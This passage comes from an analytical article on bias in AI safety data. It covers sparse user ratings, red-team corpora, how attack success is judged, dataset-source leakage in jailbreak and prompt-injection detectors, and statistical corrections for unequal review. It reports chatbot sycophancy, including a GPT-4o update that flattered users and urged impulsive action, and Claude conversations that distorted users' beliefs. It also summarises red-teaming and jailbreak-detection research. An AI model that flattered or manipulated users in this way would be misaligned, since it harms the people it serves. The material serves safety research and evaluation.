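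Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the answers they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot one to two weeks later, after adjustment for first-day usage. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts each version received. This is good evidence that the model predicts hearts, but the model would predict them equally well if they depended mostly on which users like to react.

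### Estimating the hidden groups

Wang and colleagues try to separate liking from responding. They train two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates p, the chance that a user would like the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that a user would respond. Leaving out a small constant that stabilises the arithmetic, the chance that somebody liked an uncopied answer is

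p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If p is 0.6 and t is 0.1, this probability is 57%, so silence is only weak evidence against the answer. If t is 0.9, the probability falls to 13%, because a user who liked the answer would probably have copied it.

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the current values of p and t to calculate the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the three hidden groups. The second trains both networks using these probabilities, which determine how much each answer counts as good and how much as bad in training the preference network. Wang and colleagues prove that the preference network's training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct.

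That condition assumes away much of the difficulty. The log shows how often users escalate a given kind of answer, which is p × t, and many different values of p and t give the same product. The 2% escalation rate for medication could mean that 5% of answers are harmful and users escalate 40% of those, or that 40% are harmful and users escalate 5%. The method's formulas treat the two networks identically, so swapping p and t would fit the log equally well. Telling them apart requires information from outside the log.

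To test the method, the researchers took three fully labeled datasets, divided the answers into good and bad, and hid some of the good labels to imitate users who did not respond. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has severity ratings for potential harm. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

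| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled answers counted as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best method that corrects only for unequal response | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Best existing method for unlabelled or noisy data | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Counting silence as dislike explained far less of the variation than the best methods on all three datasets, although a few existing corrections did about as badly. The new method's lead over the best existing methods is much smaller, and some of them had a lower average absolute error on two of the datasets. Its lead over counting silence as dislike shrinks as people respond more often. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers had a visible label and 0.10 when 90% did. Meta's users put a heart on 0.1% of messages,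 which is probably well below the lowest rate in this test.

The simulation leaves out the problem that motivated the method. In the simulation, the chance of a response depended on whether the answer was good, not on the topic. The paper's derivation assumes that this chance depends on the content and, given the content, not on whether the user liked the answer. This mismatch may be harmless, since a bad answer has no visible label whether or not the user responds. But the researchers then hid good labels at random, so every good answer had the same chance of keeping its label. This is Elkan and Noto's assumption, under which ordinary methods should already work. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they froze the response network, and they take this as evidence that response rates varied, but a network frozen at the wrong constant would have the same effect. The results therefore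 show that the method works well with missing labels, but not that it could handle the medication example.

The researchers also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one chatbot gave safe answers 92.6% of the time when trained with the new reward model and 83.8% when trained with the model that counted silence as bad. The simulated users responded positively only to the safer answers, but a real user who asks for something dangerous may be most likely to copy the answer that provides it.

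### Who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, study how to correct ratings when a user's likelihood of responding depends on both topic and satisfaction. They cite their own earlier publication about a deployed system. Its ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, but they estimated the true figure at 83%. Like Wang and colleagues, they simulate the users in their experiment. They use labelled answers from UltraFeedback, 62.5% of them good, and make dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

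In this simulation, the plain average of the ratings was 26%. Weighting each topic by its true share of the traffic raised the estimate only to 38%, although the same weighting was almost exact when response depended on topic alone. Each topic has three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The log contains only two numbers for each topic, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones. Morandi and Viswanathan added rough prior beliefs about response rates and got an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. They centred one of those beliefs on a response rate of 7% for satisfied users, which is also the average rate they had built into the simulation. A company would have to guess this rate, because it can count thumbs-ups per conversation but not per satisfied user.

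Estimates of how much feedback users give in chat logs depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They counted rephrased requests as negative feedback, and their sample contained many long conversations. Praise was rare in both public collections they used.

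Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users to learn why people give so little feedback. They identified four barriers: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for safety data because a person who cannot check an answer about drug doses has no reason to complain if it is wrong. Users may therefore report the most misleading errors least. In a second study, with 20 participants, an interface designed around these barriers led people to give more and better feedback. Such an interface could make silence less common, though study volunteers may be more willing to comment than the public.

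The kind of request matters too. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than random messages. In examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing an improper request. In one of the collections, many users praised the model to encourage it while they tried to break its safeguards. The researchers identified praise for the toxicity comparison with an automatic detector, which recognised only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations. The praise it missed may differ from the praise it found.

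### How well feedback trains a model

Evidence is mixed on whether this feedback improves models. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. Its score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one collection of chats and to 24.3 after training on the other.

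They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers in line with the users' comments, then trained Vicuna on the results. With the first collection, Vicuna scored 6.68 on the short questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 6.37 after training on the stronger model's fresh answers to random prompts. On WildBench, training on the rewritten answers gave the lower score, 24.5 against 28.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

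Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluation is at fault. They asked models to revise answers that real users had criticised, with and without the criticism. The larger model resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw them and 70% when it did not. The smaller model resolved 53% when it saw them and 26% when it did not. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues' benchmarks also used a language model as judge, so they may have missed real improvements.

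This reply does not settle the dispute. On real conversations, the automatic check for whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though it did well on errors the researchers had inserted. The study also measured whether feedback helps repair one answer, not whether it helps train a model.

One of its smaller findings may be the most useful for reward data. A model judged that only 47.9% of the criticisms should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a person who reviewed 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them. The researchers give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A company that labelled the first recipe as bad would penalise a good answer.

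### When users prefer the worse answer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It does not estimate how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

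Ratings can favour flattery for two reasons, which need different remedies. People who enjoy flattery may rate answers more often than people who find it irritating. The bias then comes from which users give ratings, and ratings from a random sample of users would reveal it. It may also be that most people like flattery at the moment they read it, in which case ratings would favour it even if every user gave one.

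OpenAI's account points towards the second explanation, though it doesn't rule out the first. The company writes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and it doesn't mention any difference between users who rate and users who don't. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests at OpenAI measure usage as well as ratings, so they include people who never rate an answer. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' signals were positive. It had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

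The problem was then in the users' true preferences (Y* in Wang and colleagues' notation), so a method that recovered every user's preference would have rewarded the flattery more accurately.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words in ways they often regretted, presumably because people can object to a harm only after they notice it.

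Part of this result may still be due to which users chose to leave a rating. The thumbs-up rate counts only those users, and people who were delighted with these conversations may be especially likely to rate them. The paper warns that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic. It found that worrying conversations became more common among rated ones during 2025, but it could not tell whether users or the chatbot had changed, or whether only the mix of people giving ratings had. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample.

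Refusals present the same problem in reverse. Han and colleagues found that Meta's reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users seldom reacted to them with a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### What changes with escalations

None of these studies uses conversations that staff escalated. In their statements on flagged conversations, the companies do not report how much of any reward dataset comes from those conversations. The published evidence mostly covers ratings, reactions and follow-up messages, and escalations differ from these in ways that could make the bias worse.

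An escalation often requires a user to complain and a member of staff to take the complaint seriously, so the chances of the two multiply. Suppose users complain about 40% of harmful medication answers and 4% of harmful exercise answers, as before, but staff escalate only half of the medication complaints and a quarter of the exercise ones. The recording probabilities become 20% and 1%, so medication now looks twenty times as dangerous as exercise instead of ten. Some complaints, like the one Allan Brooks made through ChatGPT, never reach staff and would look the same as no complaint in a dataset of escalations.

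A complaint may also concern a whole conversation, while a reward model scores single answers. If the company labels every answer in an escalated conversation as bad, it will penalise many good ones, including any attempted corrections. If it labels only the last answer before the complaint, it may penalise an apology and miss the harmful advice, since a user may not notice a wrong dose until several messages later.

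## Red-team corpora and the benign data beside them

Ratings and escalations depend on what users happen to report. A company can also look for harm deliberately through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Someone then chooses which attempts to keep as a corpus of harmful examples. Testers write little that is harmless, so a team training a classifier usually adds harmless examples from another source, such as office emails or ordinary questions to a chatbot.

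Building a red-team corpus can leak the label in two ways. If the team keeps only successful attempts, the corpus reflects one model's weaknesses and the opinions of whoever judged success. If the harmful and harmless examples come from different sources, anything that identifies the source also predicts the label.

### A corpus that kept its failures

An early red-teaming corpus from Anthropic kept attempts whether or not they succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers from four types of model in three sizes. The researchers assigned testers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. After each conversation, the tester rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The published dataset contains 38,961 attempts, about 35% of which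 succeeded by the testers' own ratings.

Discarding the failures would have removed about 25,000 attempts and made it impossible to calculate any model's success rate. Failures are also useful for training a classifier that judges answers. A failed attempt usually contains a harmful request and a harmless answer, and it comes from the same testers, in the same format, as the successes, so the classifier can't separate the two groups by their source. Failures are less useful for training a classifier that judges requests, because the request in a failed attempt is still harmful.

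Even a corpus that keeps every attempt lacks the kinds of attack nobody tried. About 50 people produced about 80% of this one, and a few of them repeatedly filled in a template to save time. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. In their own informal tests, they also found a type of successful attack missing from the dataset.

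Judgments of success in the corpus can also be uncertain. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 attempts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If the researchers had kept only the successes, the contents of the corpus would have depended heavily on whose ratings they used.

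### What a filter on success keeps

Suppose testers write 1,000 requests for help with weapons and 1,000 requests for fake product reviews, and try them all on two models. Model A complies with 2% of the weapons requests and 40% of the review requests. Model B complies with 40% of the weapons requests and 2% of the review requests, so each model complies with 420 of the 2,000 requests. Within each topic, whether a request works on one model is unrelated to whether it works on the other. The testers keep only the requests that worked on model A.

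| | Weapons | Fake reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests kept, because model A complied | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Kept requests with which model B also complies | 8 | 8 | 16 |

On the kept requests, model A fails every time and model B fails 3.8% of the time, although the two are equally vulnerable overall. The corpus contains 20 requests for fake reviews for every request about weapons, so a classifier trained on it to protect model B would have very few examples of the requests that model B handles worst.

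Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect in tests of language understanding. In small experiments with two datasets that people had built by writing examples to fool a model, most models scored lower, but the drop was disproportionately large for the model used to build the dataset. They also used 18 different models, one at a time, to filter out easy test questions. The choice of filter model could change how the models ranked, and filtering tended to keep questions on which annotators disagreed.

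Some practitioners do keep only the adversarial prompts that succeed. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. One had used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated harmful. The dataset therefore excluded any prompt that OpenAI's classifier missed and any whose harmful answer Llama Guard missed.

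The choice of judge can change such a corpus a great deal. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected answers from two models to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used dataset. For one method of attack, a researcher labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and counted 48 successes. The researchers then gave the same answers to several automated judges. From their results, one can work out what each judge would have put into a corpus of successes:

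| Judge | Answers kept | Kept answers the researcher also counted | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 (60%) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 (69%) | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 (82%) | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 (22%) | 35 |

OpenAI's classifier has no category for misinformation, so it missed many answers to requests for fake news. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. More than half of the 58 answers it would have kept were refusals, so training a classifier on them as harmful examples would teach it to flag refusals. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged few answers but missed nearly half of the successful attacks. The researcher's labels are one person's judgment, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. But the judges disagreed so much that at least some of these corpora would be badly wrong under any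 single definition of harm.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Teams often summarise red teaming with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

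They illustrate conceptual coherence with a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study judged a single answer per request for the rival, but for its own method it picked the most promising of 392. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is only 1%, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. So the difference between 89% and 31% may be due more to the number of tries than to the method. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 answers to each unaltered request from one model, and for 83% of requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 specialised methods had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

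If a team keeps every request that ever worked, the same formula gives the probability that a request is recorded. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 39% chance of entering the corpus after 50 tries and a 98% chance after 392. Two teams with the same requests and the same model could end up with very different corpora because one made more tries per request. A later user can't allow for this unless the teams logged the number of tries.

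Measurement validity depends largely on the judge. If α is the true success rate of single tries, the measured rate will on average be

sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

where sensitivity and specificity are the judge's. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on one model's answers but 90% and 70% on the other's. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

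The judge's precision falls when successful attacks are rare. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, three quarters of the answers it accepts are harmful if the attack works half the time, but only about 14% are if it works 5% of the time. A safer model therefore tends to produce a corpus with a larger share of false positives, even with the same judge.

The judges that Wan and colleagues tested had this problem with real answers. By hand count, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's. A study that used only one of these judges could have reported either model as safer, depending on the judge.

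### Borrowed examples and borrowed labels

Researchers often take their harmful examples from someone else's corpus. Ten of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did so. Some had few datasets to choose from, and others wanted to compare their results with earlier work. They tended to inherit the original definition of harm along with the examples. One adopted the definition of toxicity built into an older classifier. Another sampled mostly requests for illegal advice because these seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities.

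A few researchers questioned the datasets they had borrowed. One removed 100 copyright-related prompts from HarmBench, another widely used dataset, because he disagreed with how they were labelled. Two complained of repetition, and one of these said that many of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails dataset were rewordings of others. If the training and test sets contain rewordings of the same request, a classifier can score well on the test by recognising requests it saw in training.

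The interviews offer little evidence about practice inside AI companies, because fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. But published papers show a similar pattern. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The papers reused AdvBench more often than any other dataset.

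Borrowing a dataset is especially risky when its examples were labeled as a group rather than one by one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that its creators had designed to violate companies' usage policies. Ten of the prompts were about political activities. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of these, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Another prompt in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so a team that labels everything in such a set as harmful will train its classifier to block people asking for dating advice.

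### When the source gives away the label

Harmless examples, too, are usually labeled by the dataset they come from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this can inflate a classifier's results. It combines 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and instructions hidden in documents to hijack an AI agent. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign, and six contained both.

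In this collection, a prompt's source dataset is a very good predictor of whether the prompt is malicious. Based on the published dataset sizes and shares of malicious prompts, a rule that ignored a prompt's text and scored it by its dataset's malicious share would have an AUC of about 0.97. A classifier that reaches 0.97 here may therefore have learned nothing about attacks.

The study's classifiers were probes, simple models that take as input the numbers inside a language model as it reads a prompt. Fomin first tested them with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and trains on four parts to test on the fifth. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Fomin also used a leave-one-dataset-out test, which holds out each dataset in turn for testing and trains on the rest. A probe that has learned that prompts from a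 certain source are always malicious can't use that to classify prompts from a new source.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (main model) | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Under cross-validation, all four would have looked nearly perfect and almost equally good. Cross-validation also hid large differences between datasets. On the main model, the probe caught 90.8% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was held out. The false alarm rate depended on the source of the benign prompts. It was 0.4% on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. A team that measured false alarms only on ordinary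 instructions would greatly underestimate how often its filter wrongly flags real email.

A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used the language model's internal activations, broken down into more interpretable features. With the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time. Information about the source is therefore easy to find in the probe's input, but these results don't show whether the probe used it. Badgeley and colleagues answered that question for hip X-rays by matching the test images on hospital process, whereas Fomin did not run a matched test.

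Leaving out a dataset can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, only the merged dataset contained attempts to extract a password, so removing it left the probe with no examples of that kind of attack. Accuracy there fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, perhaps partly because the attack was new to the probe. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

### Datasets with both kinds of prompt

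If the whole problem were that some datasets contain only one kind of prompt, the probe should do about as well on a mixed dataset whether or not it had trained on it. Four of the mixed datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
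| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The first two gaps are large, even though an example's source is a weak predictor of its label in these datasets. Each dataset may have other regularities, such as a particular way of phrasing its malicious prompts, that help predict the label only within that dataset. The other two gaps are small, so a mixed dataset does not always produce a large gap.

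For the mixed datasets alone, Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points over five datasets and 41.1 points with the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious. The 41.1-point figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. If the average weights datasets by size, the classifier must have got about nine in ten BIPIA prompts wrong, whereas the main probe got 63.1% right. The calculation may have used a classifier trained only on mixed datasets. If so, the result is strong evidence that the gap does not depend on single-class training data. If the classifier was trained on the whole collection, the result shows only that the gap also appears on mixed test data.

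Other studies find that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone could separate the labels in all 14 public safety datasets for which the researchers could calculate a score. This is weaker evidence of leakage, since harmful and harmless requests contain different words anyway.

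Some researchers use the leave-one-dataset-out test as a substitute for real traffic. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which had no labelled production data, held out each of 13 public datasets in turn. The test is still too easy if another dataset in the collection resembles the held-out one. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench were close together in the language model's internal representation. Leaving out both at once reduced accuracy on them by another 26.5 points. The benign datasets also shared many identical prompts, so some of the harmless prompts in the test were also in the probe's training data.

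### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap, six on the main model and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets.

| Method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second network cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the data that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give each example a weight inversely proportional to its dataset's size | −1.0 |
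| Use the square root of the dataset's size instead | −0.5 |
| Give the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Delete 22 features identified as shortcuts (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to closing a gap of 8 points or more, although that gap is in AUC and the changes are in accuracy. Training against a second network had widely varying effects on individual datasets, and Fomin found no settings that reliably raised average accuracy across repeated runs. The main probe already gave malicious and benign examples equal total weight, so further balancing had little left to correct. Reweighting also cannot supply missing examples, such as benign prompts in the style of an entirely malicious dataset.

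Of the methods that failed, removing the directions that identify the dataset was the most informative. It lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the loss did not come merely from throwing away data. Some of the information that identifies a dataset must also help to identify an attack. The effects on individual datasets were much larger than the average, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails and falling by 34.4 points on a set of attacks on AI agents. If nearly all the attacks on agents come from one dataset, a method that hides the dataset will also hide much of what makes those attacks recognisable.

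To find shortcuts, Fomin took the features a classifier weighted most heavily and retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight fell by at least half when some dataset was left out. By this rule, 14 of the top 50 features were shortcuts on the main model, and 22 were on Gemma. But deleting the 14 lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Deleting shortcuts one by one is therefore unlikely to work.

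A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), gave the language model an instruction to classify the prompt before the probe took its measurements, and found that the results transferred better to left-out datasets. The researchers do not claim that the probe then detects harmfulness itself.

### Swapping the unsafe prompts

One detector seemed much less sensitive to its source of harmful examples. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it for models that process both images and text. They trained it on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless questions from GQA, a dataset about understanding pictures, each paired with a generated image. Then they replaced AdvBench with HarmBench and tested the detector again on six kinds of attack absent from its training data.

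| Model | Average AUC, trained with AdvBench | Average AUC, trained with HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.985 |

Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector learned to detect unsafe intent in general and did not overfit to one set of prompts. The result makes it unlikely that the detector relied on a quirk specific to AdvBench. How much more it shows depends on how different AdvBench and HarmBench are, and Fomin found them close together. Both consist of harmful requests that researchers collected to test language models. The probe did catch far more of AdvBench than of HarmBench, so the two are not interchangeable, but copyright requests like the 100 that one interview participant removed may explain part of that difference.

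The source of the harmless examples also stayed the same. A detector that had learned only to recognise GQA-like questions and treat everything else as suspicious could have passed the swap just as easily. This is a reasonable worry because the detector's final stage trains only on harmless examples and flags whatever looks unusual. In the main test, too, the harmless examples came from one dataset and the attacks from others, so an example's source could still predict its label.

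Liang and colleagues partly checked this possibility. They gave the detector harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from another dataset, and its average suspicion scores stayed between 0.03 and 0.13, compared with 0.22 to 0.90 for the attacks. The detector therefore does not flag everything unfamiliar. But exam questions about art are easy to tell from requests for help with a crime. A harder test would also replace the harmless source and include harmless prompts written to closely resemble the harmful ones.

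## Corrections when the reasons for recording are known

Reweighting did little to improve Fomin's probes, but the company in the invented example has more information about how its labels were collected. Its reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, so it has labels from both groups and knows the chance that a conversation in each group was labeled. Based on the reviewed conversations alone, its filter appeared to have a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 16%. Medical statisticians have several methods for estimating the true figures, 60% and 95%, from the same labels, provided labels are missing at random and overlap holds.

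### Begg and Greenes's method

The method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 relies on the fact that precision survives unequal checking if only the filter's result T influences who gets checked. The same is true of the harmful share of unflagged conversations. Bayes' rule combines these two shares with the size of each group:

sensitivity = P(T = 1) × P(Y = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) / [P(T = 1) × P(Y = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) + P(T = 0) × P(Y = 1 | T = 0, V = 1)]

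To calculate the filter's sensitivity, the analyst estimates the share of all traffic that is harmful and divides the part the filter flagged by that whole share. The analyst calculates specificity the same way, using harmless conversations and counting the part the filter did not flag.

In the example, 600 of the 5,550 flagged conversations are harmful. Reviewers also read about 945 unflagged conversations, of which about 4, or 0.42%, are harmful. Applying that rate to all 94,450 unflagged conversations gives about 400 harmful ones, so the filter caught 600 of about 1,000 harmful conversations, or 60%. That leaves about 94,050 harmless unflagged conversations and 4,950 harmless flagged ones, so the filter's specificity is 95%.

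### Inverse probability weighting

Another method gives each reviewed conversation a weight of 1/π, where π is its recording probability. A conversation that had a 1% chance of review stands for 100 conversations like it. Adding up over all the data,

sensitivity = Σ (T × V × Y / π) / Σ (V × Y / π)

Each flagged conversation in the example counts once and each reviewed unflagged one counts 100 times. The sensitivity is 600 / (600 + 4 × 100), or 60%, and the specificity is again 95%.

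The two methods agree here because dividing by the share of a group that reviewers read is the same as scaling the results up to the size of the group. Weighting is more convenient when the choice of what to review depended on several logged variables, such as the filter's score, the language and the queue, because the analyst can estimate π with a single regression. Begg and Greenes's method requires a separate group for every combination of their values.

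Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, ran into this problem in a study of prostate cancer screening. Each of 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. The most common combination of results was three negatives, in 221 men. Only one of them had a biopsy, because software had detected a lesion on his MRI scan. Begg and Greenes's method uses this one man's result to represent the other 220. It would have counted all 221 men as having significant cancer if his biopsy had found it, and would have had no result to extrapolate from if he had not had a biopsy. Day and colleagues therefore repeat the advice to biopsy a random share of the men who test negative.

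### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels by chance. The analyst fits a model to the reviewed cases, usually a logistic regression:

log [P(Y = 1 | T) / P(Y = 0 | T)] = β₀ + β₁T

A computer uses the fitted probabilities to draw a label for every unreviewed case. It repeats this many times, varying the coefficients slightly each time to reflect their uncertainty. The analyst calculates the sensitivity in each completed dataset and averages the results. The spread of these estimates across datasets shows how much uncertainty the missing labels add.

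The company has 93,505 unreviewed conversations, all unflagged. At a rate of 0.42%, a typical draw would label about 396 of them harmful. With the 4 that reviewers found, the total is again about 400.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether multiple imputation improves on Begg and Greenes's method. Harel and Zhou concluded in 2006 that it does. Alonzo (2014) reports in *Verification Bias—Impact and Methods for Correction* that de Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in Harel and Zhou's work. When de Groot and colleagues compared the two methods themselves, they found similar results when the reasons for missing labels were simple, and they recommended imputation when the reasons were more complicated or unknown. An imputation model can use many logged variables at once, but it offers no special protection against reasons that nobody logged.

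Alonzo himself recommends a combination for tests that give a score. Let ρ be a model's estimate of the chance that a case is positive. The method replaces each label with

ρ + V × (Y − ρ) / π

For an unreviewed case, this is the model's estimate. For a reviewed case, it adds the model's error, weighted up to represent similar cases that nobody reviewed. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right result if either the model for ρ or the model for π is correct. A company that draws its review sample by computer knows π exactly, so the method works even if its model of harm is poor. But if reviewers chose cases for reasons missing from the log, both models will usually be wrong.

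### How well the methods do in simulations

Arifin and Yusof compared these methods on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. Disease affected 40% or 10% of the patients, the test's sensitivity was 30%, 60% or 90%, and its specificity was 60% or 90%. They checked 80% of patients with a positive test and 40% of those with a negative one. For each of the 12 combinations, they generated 500 datasets of 200 patients and 500 of 1,000.

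Without correction, estimates of sensitivity were 14 to 17 percentage points too high when the true value was 30% or 60%. Estimates of specificity were about 17 points too low when the true value was 60% and about 8 points too low when it was 90%. With 1,000 patients, Begg and Greenes's method and inverse probability weighting both gave average estimates within one percentage point of the true values in every setting.

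The results were worse when disease was rare and the sample was small. The table shows the average error in sensitivity, in percentage points, when 10% of patients were sick and the true sensitivity and specificity were both 90%.

| Method | 200 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients checked | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| No correction | +0.5 | +4.8 |
| Begg and Greenes | −7.0 | +0.1 |
| Inverse probability weighting | −7.0 | +0.1 |
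| Multiple imputation | −12.3 | −1.3 |

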